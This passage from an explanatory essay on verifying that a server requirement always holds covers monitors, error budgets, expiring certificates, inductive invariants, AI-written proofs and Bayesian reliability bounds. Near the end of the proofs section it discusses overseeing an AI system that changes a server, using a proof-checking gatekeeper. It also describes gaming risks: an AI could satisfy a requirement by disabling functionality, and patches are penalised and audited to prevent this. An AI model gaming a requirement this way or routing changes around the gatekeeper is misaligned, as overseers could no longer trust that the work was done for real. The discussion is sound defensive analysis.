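If the requirement has an end date, a finite record can establish either that it was met or that it was violated. Suppose the company applies its five-minute rule only to outages that begin during the next 30 days. By five minutes after the 30 days end, the company can tell from the record whether any of those outages lasted too long. The requirement is therefore both a safety property and a guarantee property.

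If the number of possible states is finite, this two-sided certainty requires a fixed horizon, whether or not the property's wording includes a date. If a property had no maximum waiting time, there would be undecided traces of every length. These traces would form an infinite tree, with each trace branching into its undecided one-state extensions. Since each trace has finitely many such extensions, the tree would contain an infinite path by Kőnig's lemma. That path would be an infinite trace on which the monitor never reaches a verdict. Therefore, if every trace gets a verdict in finite time, some fixed number of states is enough for all of them.

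### A month at 99.9 per cent

Operators of online services usually combine an average with an end date. A *service-level objective* is a target for a measure of service over a stated window, such as "up 99.9 per cent of the time over 30 days". The permitted shortfall is the *error budget*, which in this example is 0.1 per cent of 43,200 minutes, or 43.2 minutes. With one snapshot a minute, the server may be down in at most 43 snapshots.

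The budget also resolves the conflict between G up and the security update that needs a restart. The restart uses one of the 43 minutes, and the company can weigh that minute against the longer outage that the update may prevent.

A monitor for the objective reports "violated" at the 44th down snapshot. It reports "satisfied" at the 43,157th up snapshot, because at most 43 of the month's snapshots can then be down. One of these must happen by the end of the month, since 43 down snapshots and 43,156 up snapshots add up to 43,199, one fewer than the month contains. The table shows when the verdict comes in some example months that start at midnight on day 1.

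| Outages during the month | Verdict | When it becomes certain |
|---|---|---|
| Down from the first minute | violated | 00:44 on day 1 |
| 30 minutes on day 3, then 20 minutes on day 12 | violated | 14th minute of the outage on day 12 |
| None | satisfied | 23:17 on day 30 |
| 30 minutes on day 3 only | satisfied | 23:47 on day 30 |
| 43 minutes on day 3 only | satisfied | midnight at the end of day 30 |

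The server can fail its monthly target within the first hour, but nobody can confirm that it has met the target before the last 43 minutes of the month, because a long enough outage could still use up the downtime budget. A check on day 15 can therefore show that the server has failed, but not that it has passed. Claims about "always" have the same asymmetry, except that they have no end date by which they can be confirmed.

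### Calendar windows and rolling windows

The month in the table is a *calendar window*, with a fixed start and end. The downtime count returns to zero at midnight on day 30. A server could therefore be down for the last 43 minutes of one window and the first 43 minutes of the next, a single outage of 86 minutes, and both windows would still meet the objective.

A *rolling window* closes this gap by requiring that, at every moment, at most 43 of the last 43,200 snapshots are down. The 86-minute outage violates this rule in the first minute after midnight. Each lost minute returns to the company's budget 30 days after it was lost, so the company never gets its whole budget back at once.

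With no end date, the rolling version is a safety property that no finite record can confirm. The same is true of "every calendar window meets the objective", though a finite record can show whether a single window, or a fixed number of them, meets it. A server that meets the rolling objective also meets every 30-day calendar objective. A server that meets every calendar objective can still fail the rolling one, but it has at most 86 minutes of downtime in any 30 days, because a 30-day stretch overlaps at most two calendar windows.

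Rolling windows take slightly more work to monitor than calendar windows. For a calendar window, a program needs the time and a running count of down snapshots. For a rolling window, it must also store the time of each counted snapshot so that it can drop the snapshot after 30 days. Kekatos and colleagues note that plain past-time temporal logic has no arithmetic for such rates. A formula can list every permitted pattern for a fixed window, but a language that supports counting is a more natural choice.

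### What the window leaves out

A verdict about 30 days does not cover day 31, so a server that met its objective keeps its "satisfied" verdict even if its disk fills up one minute after the window closes. The verdict can also become final before the window closes. In a month without outages, the monitor reports "satisfied" at 23:17 on day 30, and the company could then switch the server off for the remaining 43 minutes without changing the result. A "violated" verdict on day 12 is also final, so for the rest of the month the objective no longer distinguishes a good repair from a bad one. Many operations teams therefore watch how fast the downtime budget shrinks and put off risky changes when little of it is left.

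Somebody also has to choose the length of the window, because it changes how much downtime a given percentage allows. An objective of 99.9 per cent permits 1.44 minutes of downtime in a day, about 10 minutes in a week, 43.2 minutes in 30 days and nearly 8 hours and 46 minutes in a year of 365 days. A single eight-hour outage therefore breaks the daily, weekly and monthly objectives but not the yearly one. A shorter window is stricter and gives a result sooner, while a longer one allows for a rare serious failure but may delay the result by most of a year. The choice depends on how much an outage harms the people who use the server, since there is no logical reason to prefer one length.

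The average also does not show how the outages are distributed. One outage of 43 minutes and 43 outages of one minute use the same budget, though users may find one far worse than the other. Adding the five-minute deadline rules out the long outage, and the combined requirement over one window can still be either confirmed or refuted.

If every 30-day window meets its objective, the long-run average is at least 99.9 per cent, but the converse does not hold. A server that is down for its entire first year and up forever afterwards has a perfect long-run average, yet it fails every window in that first year. The windows are closer to what most owners care about.

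### Certificates that expire

A fixed time horizon eventually ends, but we can keep extending it. A *certificate* here is a finite piece of evidence for a claim about future behaviour, together with the assumptions it rests on. If a certificate has an expiry date, its holder must produce new evidence before then, and anyone who relies on it can treat an expired certificate as no evidence.

Website certificates work this way. When a browser opens a secure connection to a site, it checks a digital certificate showing that the site's operator controls the domain name. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues these certificates for free, first requires the operator to prove control, for instance by placing a file with a random code at a given address on the site. Its standard certificate lasts 90 days, and it recommends renewing after about 60, which leaves a month to fix a failed renewal.

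The check covers only the moment when it takes place. The rest of the 90 days depends on assumptions, chiefly that the domain does not change hands and that nobody steals the site's secret key. If one of these fails, the certificate can remain in use until somebody revokes it or it expires, so a shorter lifetime limits the damage. Browser makers and certificate issuers have agreed to shorten the maximum lifetime in steps, to 200 days from March 2026 and 47 days from March 2029.

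In temporal logic terms, the scheme replaces "the operator always controls the domain" with "at every moment, the last successful check is at most 90 days old". This is a safety property about the past, and a browser can test it at any moment by reading a date. No number of renewals can confirm that the operator will still control the domain in ten years, but a browser only has to determine whether to connect now.

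Renewal is itself a maintenance task, however, and it can fail. In December 2018 an expired certificate in Ericsson network software cut off mobile data for tens of millions of customers of the British operator O2, although their phones and the network's hardware were working. Expiry dates keep systems from relying on old evidence, but they also mean that a missed renewal can cause an outage by itself.

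Each Monday episode could end with a certificate for the server that lasts eight days. It might certify that the disk has room for eight more days of data at the present rate of growth, and that no licence or web certificate expires before then. The eighth day gives the company some time to react if the next episode fails. If the certificate lapses, the company knows that its evidence is out of date, but the server isn't necessarily about to go down.

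## Proving "always" from a model of the system

The eight-day certificate for the server's disk expires because it depends on a forecast. If the company knows every way the disk's contents can change each day, it can prove that the disk never fills. Such a proof is finite but covers every future state, and it stays valid as long as the server behaves like the model. Its central part is an *inductive invariant*, a condition that holds at the start and that every possible step preserves.

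### A disk that never fills

Suppose the server writes its logs to a separate 100 GB disk. Two numbers describe the state: u, the gigabytes of logs on the disk, and c, the number of days since the last clean-up. Both start at zero, and only two kinds of step can change them:

- **Write.** While c is below 7, the server can add up to 10 GB of logs in a day. This raises c by 1.
- **Clean up.** When c is 7, a script deletes the oldest logs until at most 20 GB remain. This resets c to 0.

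The company wants G p, where p is the condition u ≤ 100. G p is true here because each week after a clean-up starts with at most 20 GB and adds at most 70 GB.

To prove it formally, we need a condition I that passes three tests:

1. I is true in every initial state.
2. If I is true in a state, it is still true after any step that the system can take from there.
3. Every state in which I is true also satisfies p.

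The first two tests make I an inductive invariant. If some trace contained a state where I is false, there would be an earliest one. It could not be the initial state, by test 1, so I would be true in the state just before it, which contradicts test 2. Therefore I is always true, and by test 3 so is p.

We cannot use p itself as I, because p fails the second test. A disk with 95 GB of logs on the day of a clean-up satisfies p, and one more day can bring it to 105 GB. The server never reaches the first state, but p does not rule it out. We therefore have to *strengthen* p by adding what we know about the weekly cycle.

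| Candidate for I | True at the start | Preserved by every step | Implies u ≤ 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u ≤ 100 | yes | no | yes |
| u ≤ 20 + 10c | yes | yes | no |
| u ≤ 20 + 10c, and c ≤ 7 | yes | yes | yes |

The third candidate passes all three tests. A write adds at most 10 to the left side of u ≤ 20 + 10c and exactly 10 to the right side, and a clean-up leaves u at most 20 GB and c at 0. Since c never exceeds 7, u never exceeds 90. The second candidate fails only because it doesn't limit c.

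Other invariants would also work, such as "u ≤ 30 + 10c, and c ≤ 7", which passes the same tests and leaves 10 GB of slack. This condition can't be loosened further, because from any fuller state the logs could overflow the disk before the next clean-up.

Whenever G p is true of a model, the set of all states the system can reach is a suitable invariant. The difficulty is finding a usable description of that set, or of a larger invariant that still excludes every violation. No algorithm can do this in every case for programs with unlimited memory, because such an algorithm could be used to decide whether any given program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

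### Searching every reachable state

If the system has finitely many states, a model checker can visit all the reachable ones. It starts from the initial states, follows every possible step and lists the states it has visited. If it finds a state that violates p, it returns the path that led there, which is a bad prefix. Otherwise, once every step from a listed state leads to a state already on the list, G p is proved, and the list is an inductive invariant. Edmund Clarke, Allen Emerson and Joseph Sifakis shared the 2007 Turing Award for developing model checking.

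With u in whole gigabytes, the disk has 448 reachable states, in which u ranges from 21 just after a clean-up to 91 just before one. A laptop can check them in well under a second.

Model checking can also prove requirements that no finite record can prove or refute, such as G F up, "the server is up infinitely often". If a finite-state system violates G F up, some run eventually stays down forever. That run must visit some down state twice, so the model contains a reachable loop of down states. The model checker searches for such a loop. If there is none, every outage in the model ends.

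The number of states grows very quickly with the size of the system. Ten such disks with independent schedules have 448¹⁰ combined states, about 3 × 10²⁶, which is far too many to list. Much of the research since the 1980s has been about how to avoid listing states one by one, for instance by representing a large set of them with a single formula.

### Longer induction steps and automatic guesses

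*k-induction* often avoids the need to find a stronger condition. It checks whether p always holds in the next state after k consecutive states with p, rather than after just one. A separate check confirms that p holds in the first k states of every run.

For the disk, k = 8 is enough. The eight steps between nine consecutive states always include a clean-up, which leaves at most 20 GB of logs, and at most seven days of writing can follow it. The logs therefore take up at most 90 GB in the ninth state. With k = 7 the proof fails, because a disk could start the week with 91 GB of logs, receive nothing for six days and then receive 10 GB.

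A harmless-looking change to the model can make this method fail. Suppose the company can switch the server off for a day, which changes neither u nor c. An unreachable state with 95 GB and c = 0 can then repeat any number of times before an overflow, so the proof fails for every k. The usual remedy is to consider only sequences in which all k states differ. For a finite-state system, this guarantees that some k works, though it may be impractically large. The invariant from the table still works without this remedy, because a day on which nothing changes preserves every condition.

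Programs can also search for invariants. Houdini, a tool that Cormac Flanagan and Rustan Leino published in 2001, starts with a long list of guesses, such as u ≤ 50, u ≤ 100, c ≤ 7 and u ≤ 20 + 10c. It assumes they all hold, discards any that a step can then break, and repeats this with the remaining guesses until no step can break any of them. Here it would discard only u ≤ 50. Aaron Bradley's IC3 algorithm of 2011 instead starts from a state that makes an induction step fail, such as "95 GB, c = 0". It shows that no run can reach that state within a certain number of steps, then tries to exclude a group of similar states at once.

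Language models can now supply the guesses too. They suit this role because a wrong guess wastes time but cannot lead to a false proof, as long as an independent program runs the three tests.

### A monitor that can answer "satisfied"

A model can also let a monitor confirm during a run that a requirement will always hold. In Bollig's example, every run of a system consists of some finite number of ordinary steps, then either one event r or one error e, and then ordinary steps forever. The requirement is that no error ever occurs. While the monitor has read only ordinary steps, its verdict is "undecided", because both outcomes are still possible. The verdict becomes "violated" if it reads e and "satisfied" if it reads r, since in this model no error can occur after r.

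*Predictive monitoring* uses knowledge about the system, which Henzinger and Saraç represent in *Monitorability Under Assumptions* as a set A of traces that the system might produce. A finite trace *positively determines* a property under A if every continuation within A satisfies the property. If A contains all traces, such a finite trace is an ordinary good prefix. If a proof establishes G p for every trace in A, the monitor can report "satisfied" before reading anything.

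Between these extremes, the monitor can reach a verdict only after the right observation. Suppose the company takes over a server with the same clean-up script, and the monitor can measure the 60 GB of logs on the disk but not the time since the last clean-up. If the last clean-up was today, the logs could reach 130 GB within a week, so the verdict is undecided. If the disk has not overflowed by the next clean-up, the state at that point satisfies the invariant and the verdict becomes "satisfied" for the whole future. Observing that single state is enough, which is also why an invariant can serve as a contract between one episode and the next.

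Assumptions can make a verdict possible for requirements that otherwise have none. Henzinger and Saraç consider the requirement that every request is eventually acknowledged. They assume that if a second request arrives before the first is acknowledged, no acknowledgement will ever come again. Two requests in a row then violate the requirement.

A stronger assumption can make monitoring harder. For example, the requirement "the server never loses customer data, and every outage eventually ends" is monitorable only because a monitor can detect data loss. If the monitor assumes that data loss is impossible, it can never reach a verdict.

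All these verdicts depend on the model. If the model allows steps that the real system never takes, a proof may fail even though the property holds in the real system, but any "always" that is proved is still true. If the model omits a step that the real system can take, a property proved from the model may be false of the real system.

A monitor can check for such omissions. If the logs grow by 14 GB in one day, the server has done something the model does not allow, and the proof no longer applies. But "every step of the server is one that the model allows" is itself an "always" claim about the real server, and no finite record can confirm it. The proof therefore replaces one "always" claim with another, which is useful if the company has better grounds for the second, for instance because it can read the clean-up script's code.

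### The description and the thing itself

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how anyone could show that software meets requirements such as fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour for civil aircraft. They raised two problems with using proofs.

The first problem is that proofs can contain errors, whether a person or a program writes them. One could in principle assign a probability to a proof being wrong, but it would be hard to estimate and hard to use. Even someone who knew that a proof was wrong would not know whether the system failed often or almost never. Littlewood and Strigini expected better techniques to greatly reduce this problem.

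They considered the second problem more fundamental. A proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and that description may not match reality. Bridge builders allow for the same gap with a safety margin, by making the structure stronger than the calculation requires. Software has no clear equivalent, because it fails under particular combinations of events rather than under too much of some measurable stress. They thought that proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they knew of no such problem.

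The first problem has become much smaller. In a modern proof assistant, a small program called the kernel checks every step, so nobody has to trust the author of the proof. The kernel can still have faults. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about the proof assistant Lean, mentions a *soundness bug* in Lean, a fault that can let a checker accept an invalid proof. It concludes that a check in Lean is an important signal, but that readers should run further tests if an AI system wrote the code. Such faults are rare, and repairing one fixes the checker for all later proofs.

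### Proofs for 123 libraries

Proofs were rare for a long time because they took so much work. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about twenty person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that Anthropic's model Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks.

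*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline for proving that a program never crashes. Many open-source projects already have *fuzz harnesses*, short test programs that pass random input to a library to try to make it crash. The pipeline compiles a library and its harness into one program for RISC-V, an open processor design, with extra checks that turn invalid memory access into a visible crash. It then generates the statement that this program never crashes. Claude writes a proof, typically about 600,000 lines long, and the kernel of the proof assistant Rocq checks it. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library, and the pipeline generates a new statement for the patched program.

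The proofs cover 239 harnesses. Each proof shows that for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program ends normally, without a memory error or a failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all. The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs, some of which appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes.

The proof explicitly assumes that the program runs as a single thread, within a fixed memory budget, on a processor and a Linux system that behave like their formal models. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, quotes Anthropic and Theorem's own remark that most people instead use x86 or ARM processors and a different standard C library, glibc. Leip reports a first proof for an x86 program with glibc, under a narrower set of assumptions. For example, the processor must match the one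 in the developers' test machine, and nothing outside the program may interfere with it. The theorem also allows the program to crash during start-up, before its main part begins.

A harness handles one input and exits, so its proof covers all inputs but not all future time. The proof extends to any number of runs because each run starts from the same state. For a program that keeps its state between uses, such as a server, the proof needs an invariant.

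Lim and colleagues give the example of a small library with functions to open, read and close a data stream. The harness opens a stream, reads once and closes it, and the pipeline can prove that this never crashes. But the read function compares the requested length with the size of the whole stream instead of with what is left. If a client opens a 64-byte stream and reads 40 bytes twice, the second read runs 16 bytes past the end. The missing invariant is that the reading position never exceeds the size of the stream. Only a harness that reads more than once would reveal that the read function violates it.

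Lim and colleagues therefore propose harnesses that turn their input into an arbitrary sequence of permitted calls, so that a proof would cover every client that follows the library's rules. They wrote them for 29 of the 32 libraries whose proofs were public. On average, the new harnesses include 89.3 per cent of a library's functions, compared with 22.1 per cent for the originals. Testing with the new harnesses also exposed new bugs. Lim and colleagues have not proved that the libraries pass. They offer the harnesses as a challenge to others, since the proofs would need invariants for states that persist over arbitrarily many calls.

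However, such proofs are possible for entire systems. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports that AI agents helped to verify xv6, a small operating-system kernel used for teaching. The theorem covers every execution of the modelled machine, in whatever order its processors and devices act. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code, and the proof has about 1.6 million. The project took 102 days from the first idea and uncovered 11 bugs in xv6.

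It also uncovered a bug in the formal model of the RISC-V processor, which the proof had to assume was correct. Littlewood and Strigini worried about this kind of mismatch. But many projects use this model, so correcting it benefits every later proof that relies on it, and anyone can compare it with real chips. A gap between the model and the world remains, but more people look for errors in a shared model than in one built for a single project.

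Finding the right statement to prove is harder to share in this way because the statement differs from one system to the next. In October 2025, Succinct Labs and Nethermind announced a joint effort to verify all the core components of SP1 Hypercube, software that produces proofs that a program ran correctly. After a bug in SP1 Hypercube, *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) clarified that the effort had established strong security properties for certain parts of the system. Users can't tell from a verified system's name which parts or properties the proof covers.

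This concern is greater when an AI system writes the model and the statement as well as the proof. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how an Anthropic engineer asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise a piece of the company's own software. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed code changes that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus, whose employer sells verification services, call this an excellent way to find bugs but point out that it does not yet show the code is correct. Somebody still has to check that the model resembles the code and that the statement is what the owner wants.

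For the company's server, a proof could establish that the logs never fill the disk or that no request can crash the web software. It could not establish G up without further assumptions, because power supplies fail and people unplug cables. It can show that the server is always up provided that the hardware works and the operating system behaves as modelled. Such a proof can also raise the prior probability that the software has no faults, which affects what can be inferred from a long run without failure.

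### When an update changes the system

Maintenance is a particular problem for this method because it keeps changing the system that the proof is about. Three possible updates to the server's logging illustrate the effects such changes can have.

| Update | Old invariant: u ≤ 20 + 10c, and c ≤ 7 | Is u ≤ 100 still always true? |
|---|---|---|
| Compression limits the logs to 6 GB a day | still holds | yes, by the old proof |
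| The clean-up leaves up to 28 GB | fails after a clean-up | yes, with u ≤ 28 + 10c |
| More detailed logging writes up to 15 GB a day | fails after a write | no, the first week can produce 105 GB |

Compression needs no new proof, because every step of the updated system is one the old model already allowed. Researchers call this relation *refinement*. The second update breaks the old invariant but not the requirement, so the proof needs repair. If the company had used the looser invariant u ≤ 30 + 10c from the start, this update would have preserved it. When a system changes often, it therefore helps to prove only as much as the requirement needs.

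The third update makes the requirement false, and the failed proof shows this before the disk overflows. The company could fix this by cleaning up every five days, since u ≤ 20 + 15c with c ≤ 5 keeps the logs within 95 GB. But suppose it installs the new script six days after the last clean-up. If the script runs a clean-up only when c equals 5, it will never run one, because c has already passed 5, and the logs will keep growing. The new invariant holds for a server that starts empty, but this server violates it when the script is installed. An update therefore also requires a check that the system's current state satisfies the new invariant.

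Real proofs are easier to invalidate than this one. The proofs for the 123 libraries are about machine code, so even a new compiler version can change the program they describe. The system's environment can also change without any update to the software. A new processor would fall outside the assumptions of Leip's proof, and a popular new feature on the website could double the logs overnight.

Littlewood and Strigini note that an attempt to fix a fault may introduce a new one, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new one might be. The only way they saw to regain confidence was to run the software for a long time without seeing a failure caused by the fix. On a server that is updated weekly, no version runs that long. A proof for the new version gives confidence without the wait, so it is more valuable for software that is being maintained than for software that nobody changes,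 provided that somebody can produce it before the next update.

That was infeasible when each proof took twenty person-years. It is much more plausible if AI agents can repair a proof along with the code. Lim and colleagues expect agents to repair proofs as each library changes and a checker to validate them.

This also suggests how to handle an AI system that decides each Monday what to change. Nobody has a reliable model of those decisions, but the company may not need one. It can install a gatekeeper that accepts a change only with a checked proof that the updated server still satisfies the requirement and that its current state satisfies the new invariant. The model then treats the AI system as able to make any change that passes this check. The result covers only changes that go through the gatekeeper, so the AI system must have no other way to alter the server.

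The AI system must also be unable to change the requirement, and the requirement must be hard to meet by making the software useless. For example, a server that has stopped working never fills its disk, because it writes no logs. The pipeline for the 123 libraries faced the same risk, since Claude could have made a program crash-free by removing most of its functionality. The pipeline's designers penalised patches, gave extra credit for proofs of which inputs a patch affected, and logged every patch for an audit.

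## What a long run without failure shows

Nobody has a reliable model of everything on the company's server, so some of the company's confidence has to come from experience. After a year without an outage, a monitor for G up still outputs "undecided", but most people would trust the server more. Statisticians can measure that extra trust by treating the run as evidence about an unknown probability of failure.

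### The 3/n bound

Suppose a program on the server processes customer orders. Each order makes it fail with the same unknown probability p, whatever happened with the other orders. The probability that n orders in a row succeed is then (1 − p)^n. The usual 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which this probability drops to 5 per cent:

1. Set (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and take logarithms, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.
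2. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p.
3. Therefore p ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 orders without a failure, the upper bound on p is 1 in 1,000. If p were any higher, the program would have had more than a 95 per cent chance of failing at least once during the run.

Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers*, used the exact formula to plan tests of software that estimates customers' ages at self-checkout tills. They wanted 95 per cent confidence that the software misses at most 5, 0.5 or 0.2 per cent of under-age customers. The formula gave 58.4, 597.6 and 1,496.3 correct results in a row, which they rounded up to 60, 600 and 1,500, the same numbers that 3/n gives. They treat the formula as a rule of thumb because such software's chance of error varies from face to face.

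The 95 per cent describes how often the method gives a correct bound, not the probability that p lies below this one. It also does not directly tell the company what to expect next. If the server has had no outage for 52 weeks, and weeks are independent, the bound is about 5.6 per cent per week. But a server with exactly that failure probability has only a 5 per cent chance of getting through another 52 weeks, because that is how we defined the bound. So at this level of confidence, a year without an outage does not rule out a server that will very probably fail in the next year.

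### Even odds of the same again

Littlewood and Strigini preferred a Bayesian calculation because it gives a probability for the next failure itself. The calculation starts with a *prior*, a distribution expressing beliefs held before seeing the data, and uses the data to update it to a *posterior*. Suppose the program fails at a constant but unknown rate λ per hour and has run for t₀ hours without failing.

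1. For a given λ, the probability of no failure in t₀ hours is e^(−λt₀).
2. The prior treats all rates from zero upwards as equally plausible.
3. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the total is 1 gives the posterior density t₀e^(−λt₀).
4. For a given λ, the probability of surviving a further t hours is e^(−λt). Averaging this over the posterior gives ∫ e^(−λt) t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀/(t₀ + t), where the integral runs from zero to infinity.

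After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving one more hour, a 50 per cent chance of surviving another 1,000, about a 9 per cent chance of surviving another 10,000 and about a 0.1 per cent chance of surviving another million. The chance of surviving as long again is 50 per cent for a run of any length.

Littlewood and Strigini called the flat prior rather unrealistic. They chose it because a more common way to represent ignorance gives a posterior that does not add up to 1 when there are no failures. They therefore also asked what someone with real prior beliefs would need to believe before the test. In one of their examples, the requirement is a median time to failure of a million hours, and the test lasts 1,000 hours. The assessor puts the chance of surviving a million hours at 45.8 per cent beforehand and at the required 50 per cent afterwards,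 so the test adds about four percentage points.

### Tests that would take a million years

Longer tests would help, but the most demanding requirements would need impractically long ones. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so testers running one copy would expect to wait about 1.14 million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years, and Butler and Finelli noted that such systems are so expensive that budgets rarely allow for more than ten. A test without failures would be no shorter, since the 3/n bound requires 3 × 10¹⁰ hours to show the same failure rate.

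Such requirements are less excessive than they look. Littlewood and Strigini point out that at a rate of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Fixing each fault that testing finds and extrapolating the improvement can still require decades of testing. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to about 0.0008 over six successive versions of a program. If the trend continued, the program would reach 10⁻⁹ failures per hour after about 17 faults were removed. Finding the last of them would take 42 years, even with tests running at a thousand times normal speed. Progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini cite a study of some large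 systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Another shortcut is redundancy. Suppose three separately written programs vote on every output, and each fails independently on one run in a million. Two of them then fail together on only about three runs in a trillion, or about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour at one run per second. But if the programs may share mistakes, the rate could be as high as about 10⁻² per hour. Butler and Finelli show that ruling out shared mistakes by experiment requires the same impossibly long tests.

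Computers have become much faster since then, and simulated tests much cheaper. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that this extends what testing can show, but add that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the outputs would detect a wrong one. They also reject the idea, which some readers had taken from their earlier paper, that one numerical limit applies to all systems. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can afford to collect.

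### The chance that there are no faults at all

As the future period t grows without limit, t₀/(t₀ + t) tends to zero. The probability of survival also tends to zero under any other prior, however optimistic, that gives no probability to a failure rate of exactly zero, because a program with any positive constant failure rate eventually fails.

Software can have a rate of exactly zero, though. As Butler and Finelli note, it does not wear out, and it is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, build a theory of certification on this possibility. Let f be the probability that the software has no faults, and let q be its probability of failure per use if it does have faults. The probability of surviving n independent uses is then

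f + (1 − f)(1 − q)^n.

The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the first does not depend on n. With f = 0.9 and q = 0.001, the probability of surviving 1,000 uses is about 93.7 per cent, and the probability of surviving forever is 90 per cent. This is the only statistical way to support a claim about "always". It does not work for disks or power supplies, which wear out.

"No faults" here means no faults that could cause the kind of failure in question. A program with a misspelled menu can still have no faults that could cause a crash.

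Rushby and colleagues argue that this explains how aircraft certification works. The standard DO-178C lists 71 objectives for the most critical software, largely checks on requirements, designs and code. These checks do not measure how often the software fails, but they can give reason to believe that it has no serious faults. Littlewood and Strigini likewise wrote in 2011 that good development practice is evidence for a "probability of perfection" rather than for a particular failure rate.

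A machine-checked proof can justify a high value of f for the faults it covers. The past record of a development method justifies less. If the last n products of a method all met their requirement, and an assessor began with no opinion of the method, the expected chance that the next product will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or about 95.5 per cent after 20 successes. Littlewood and Strigini think even this is optimistic, because new products differ from old ones and few methods have well-documented results.

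### Two limits that give different answers

An assessor can rarely justify a complete prior. *Conservative Bayesian inference*, which Peter Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, requires only probabilities for a few ranges of the failure probability, not how belief is distributed within each range. The method then gives the least favourable result over all priors that fit these probabilities. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, used it to combine a probability of fault-freeness with a record of operation. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, worked out the general solution.

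Suppose the company believes the following about its order program before it goes into service:

- With probability 60 per cent, it has no faults.
- With probability 30 per cent, it has faults but fails on at most 1 in 10,000 orders.
- With probability 10 per cent, it fails more often than that.

Applying Salako and Muhammad's formulas to these priors gives the lowest confidence in failure-free operation that is consistent with them:

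| Orders so far, all without failure | Next 10,000 orders | Next 1,000,000 orders | All future orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 10,000 | 87.4% | 65.3% | 64.0% |
| 100,000 | 98.5% | 74.2% | 66.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.8% | 89.9% | 66.7% |

In the two columns with a fixed horizon, confidence rises towards 100 per cent as successes accumulate. In the last column it never exceeds two thirds. Salako and Muhammad prove that both patterns are general. With k past successes and m future uses, worst-case confidence tends to 1 if m stays fixed while k grows. If k stays fixed while m grows, it falls to the smallest posterior probability of fault-freeness. In this example, that is

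0.6 / (0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9999^k).

The record steadily reduces the last term in the denominator, because a program that fails on more than 1 in 10,000 orders would probably have failed by now. It cannot reduce the 0.3, which covers every failure probability from 1 in 10,000 down towards zero, and some of these are always too small to detect from the record. After a million successes, the program might still fail on 1 order in 100 million. A program with that failure rate had a 99 per cent chance of completing the million orders without failing, but it will fail eventually.

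The two-thirds limit depends on this worst-case reading. If the company spread the 30 per cent evenly between zero and 1 in 10,000, its probability of fault-freeness would rise to about 95 per cent after 100,000 successes and 99.5 per cent after a million. With any single prior that gives fault-freeness some probability, a long enough perfect run brings that probability arbitrarily close to 1. But the speed depends on how much of the remaining belief lies very close to zero, and the company has no evidence about that. It needs a reason to prefer one way of spreading the belief to justify the higher figures.

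Conservative assumptions also increase the number of failure-free demands needed to support a claim. Salako and Muhammad consider the claim that a program has a 99 per cent chance of handling its next 46 demands. With a uniform prior, 4,602 demands without failure are enough. If the assessor keeps only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges, the worst case requires between about 39,000 and 47,000, depending on where the ranges meet.

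A single failure changes the result much more, because it proves that the software has a fault. The first term in Rushby's formula then becomes zero, and so does the worst-case confidence that the software will never fail again. If the only starting information is a probability that the software is fault-free, as in Strigini and Povyakalo's case, one failure reduces worst-case confidence to zero even over short horizons.

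### When the tests are not independent

All these results assume that uses are independent, but the server's snapshots are not. A server that is up at 10:00 will almost certainly be up at 10:01, so a week of 10,080 snapshots is far weaker evidence than 10,080 independent tests.

In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) examine what happens if the assessor merely suspects such a connection. Their model has two unknowns, the overall probability x that a use fails and the probability λ that a use fails if the previous one failed. If λ = x, the uses are independent. If λ is larger, failures cluster and so do successes. In the extreme case, λ = 1, the first use determines all the others. A system with a failure probability slightly above 1 in 10,000 then has a chance of just under 99.99 per cent of passing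 any number of tests, so tests after the first provide no information.

If this kind of dependence has any nonzero prior probability, worst-case confidence in a limit on the failure probability rises at first, peaks and then falls to zero as successful tests accumulate. A good system that fails independently on 1 use in 100,000 has only about a 0.005 per cent chance of passing a million tests, while a worse system with completely dependent tests has a chance of nearly 100 per cent. Confidence falls because the perfect record is about 22,000 times as likely with the worse system. In practice, tests may be dependent in this way because they are all too easy or because the program that checks the results misses failures.

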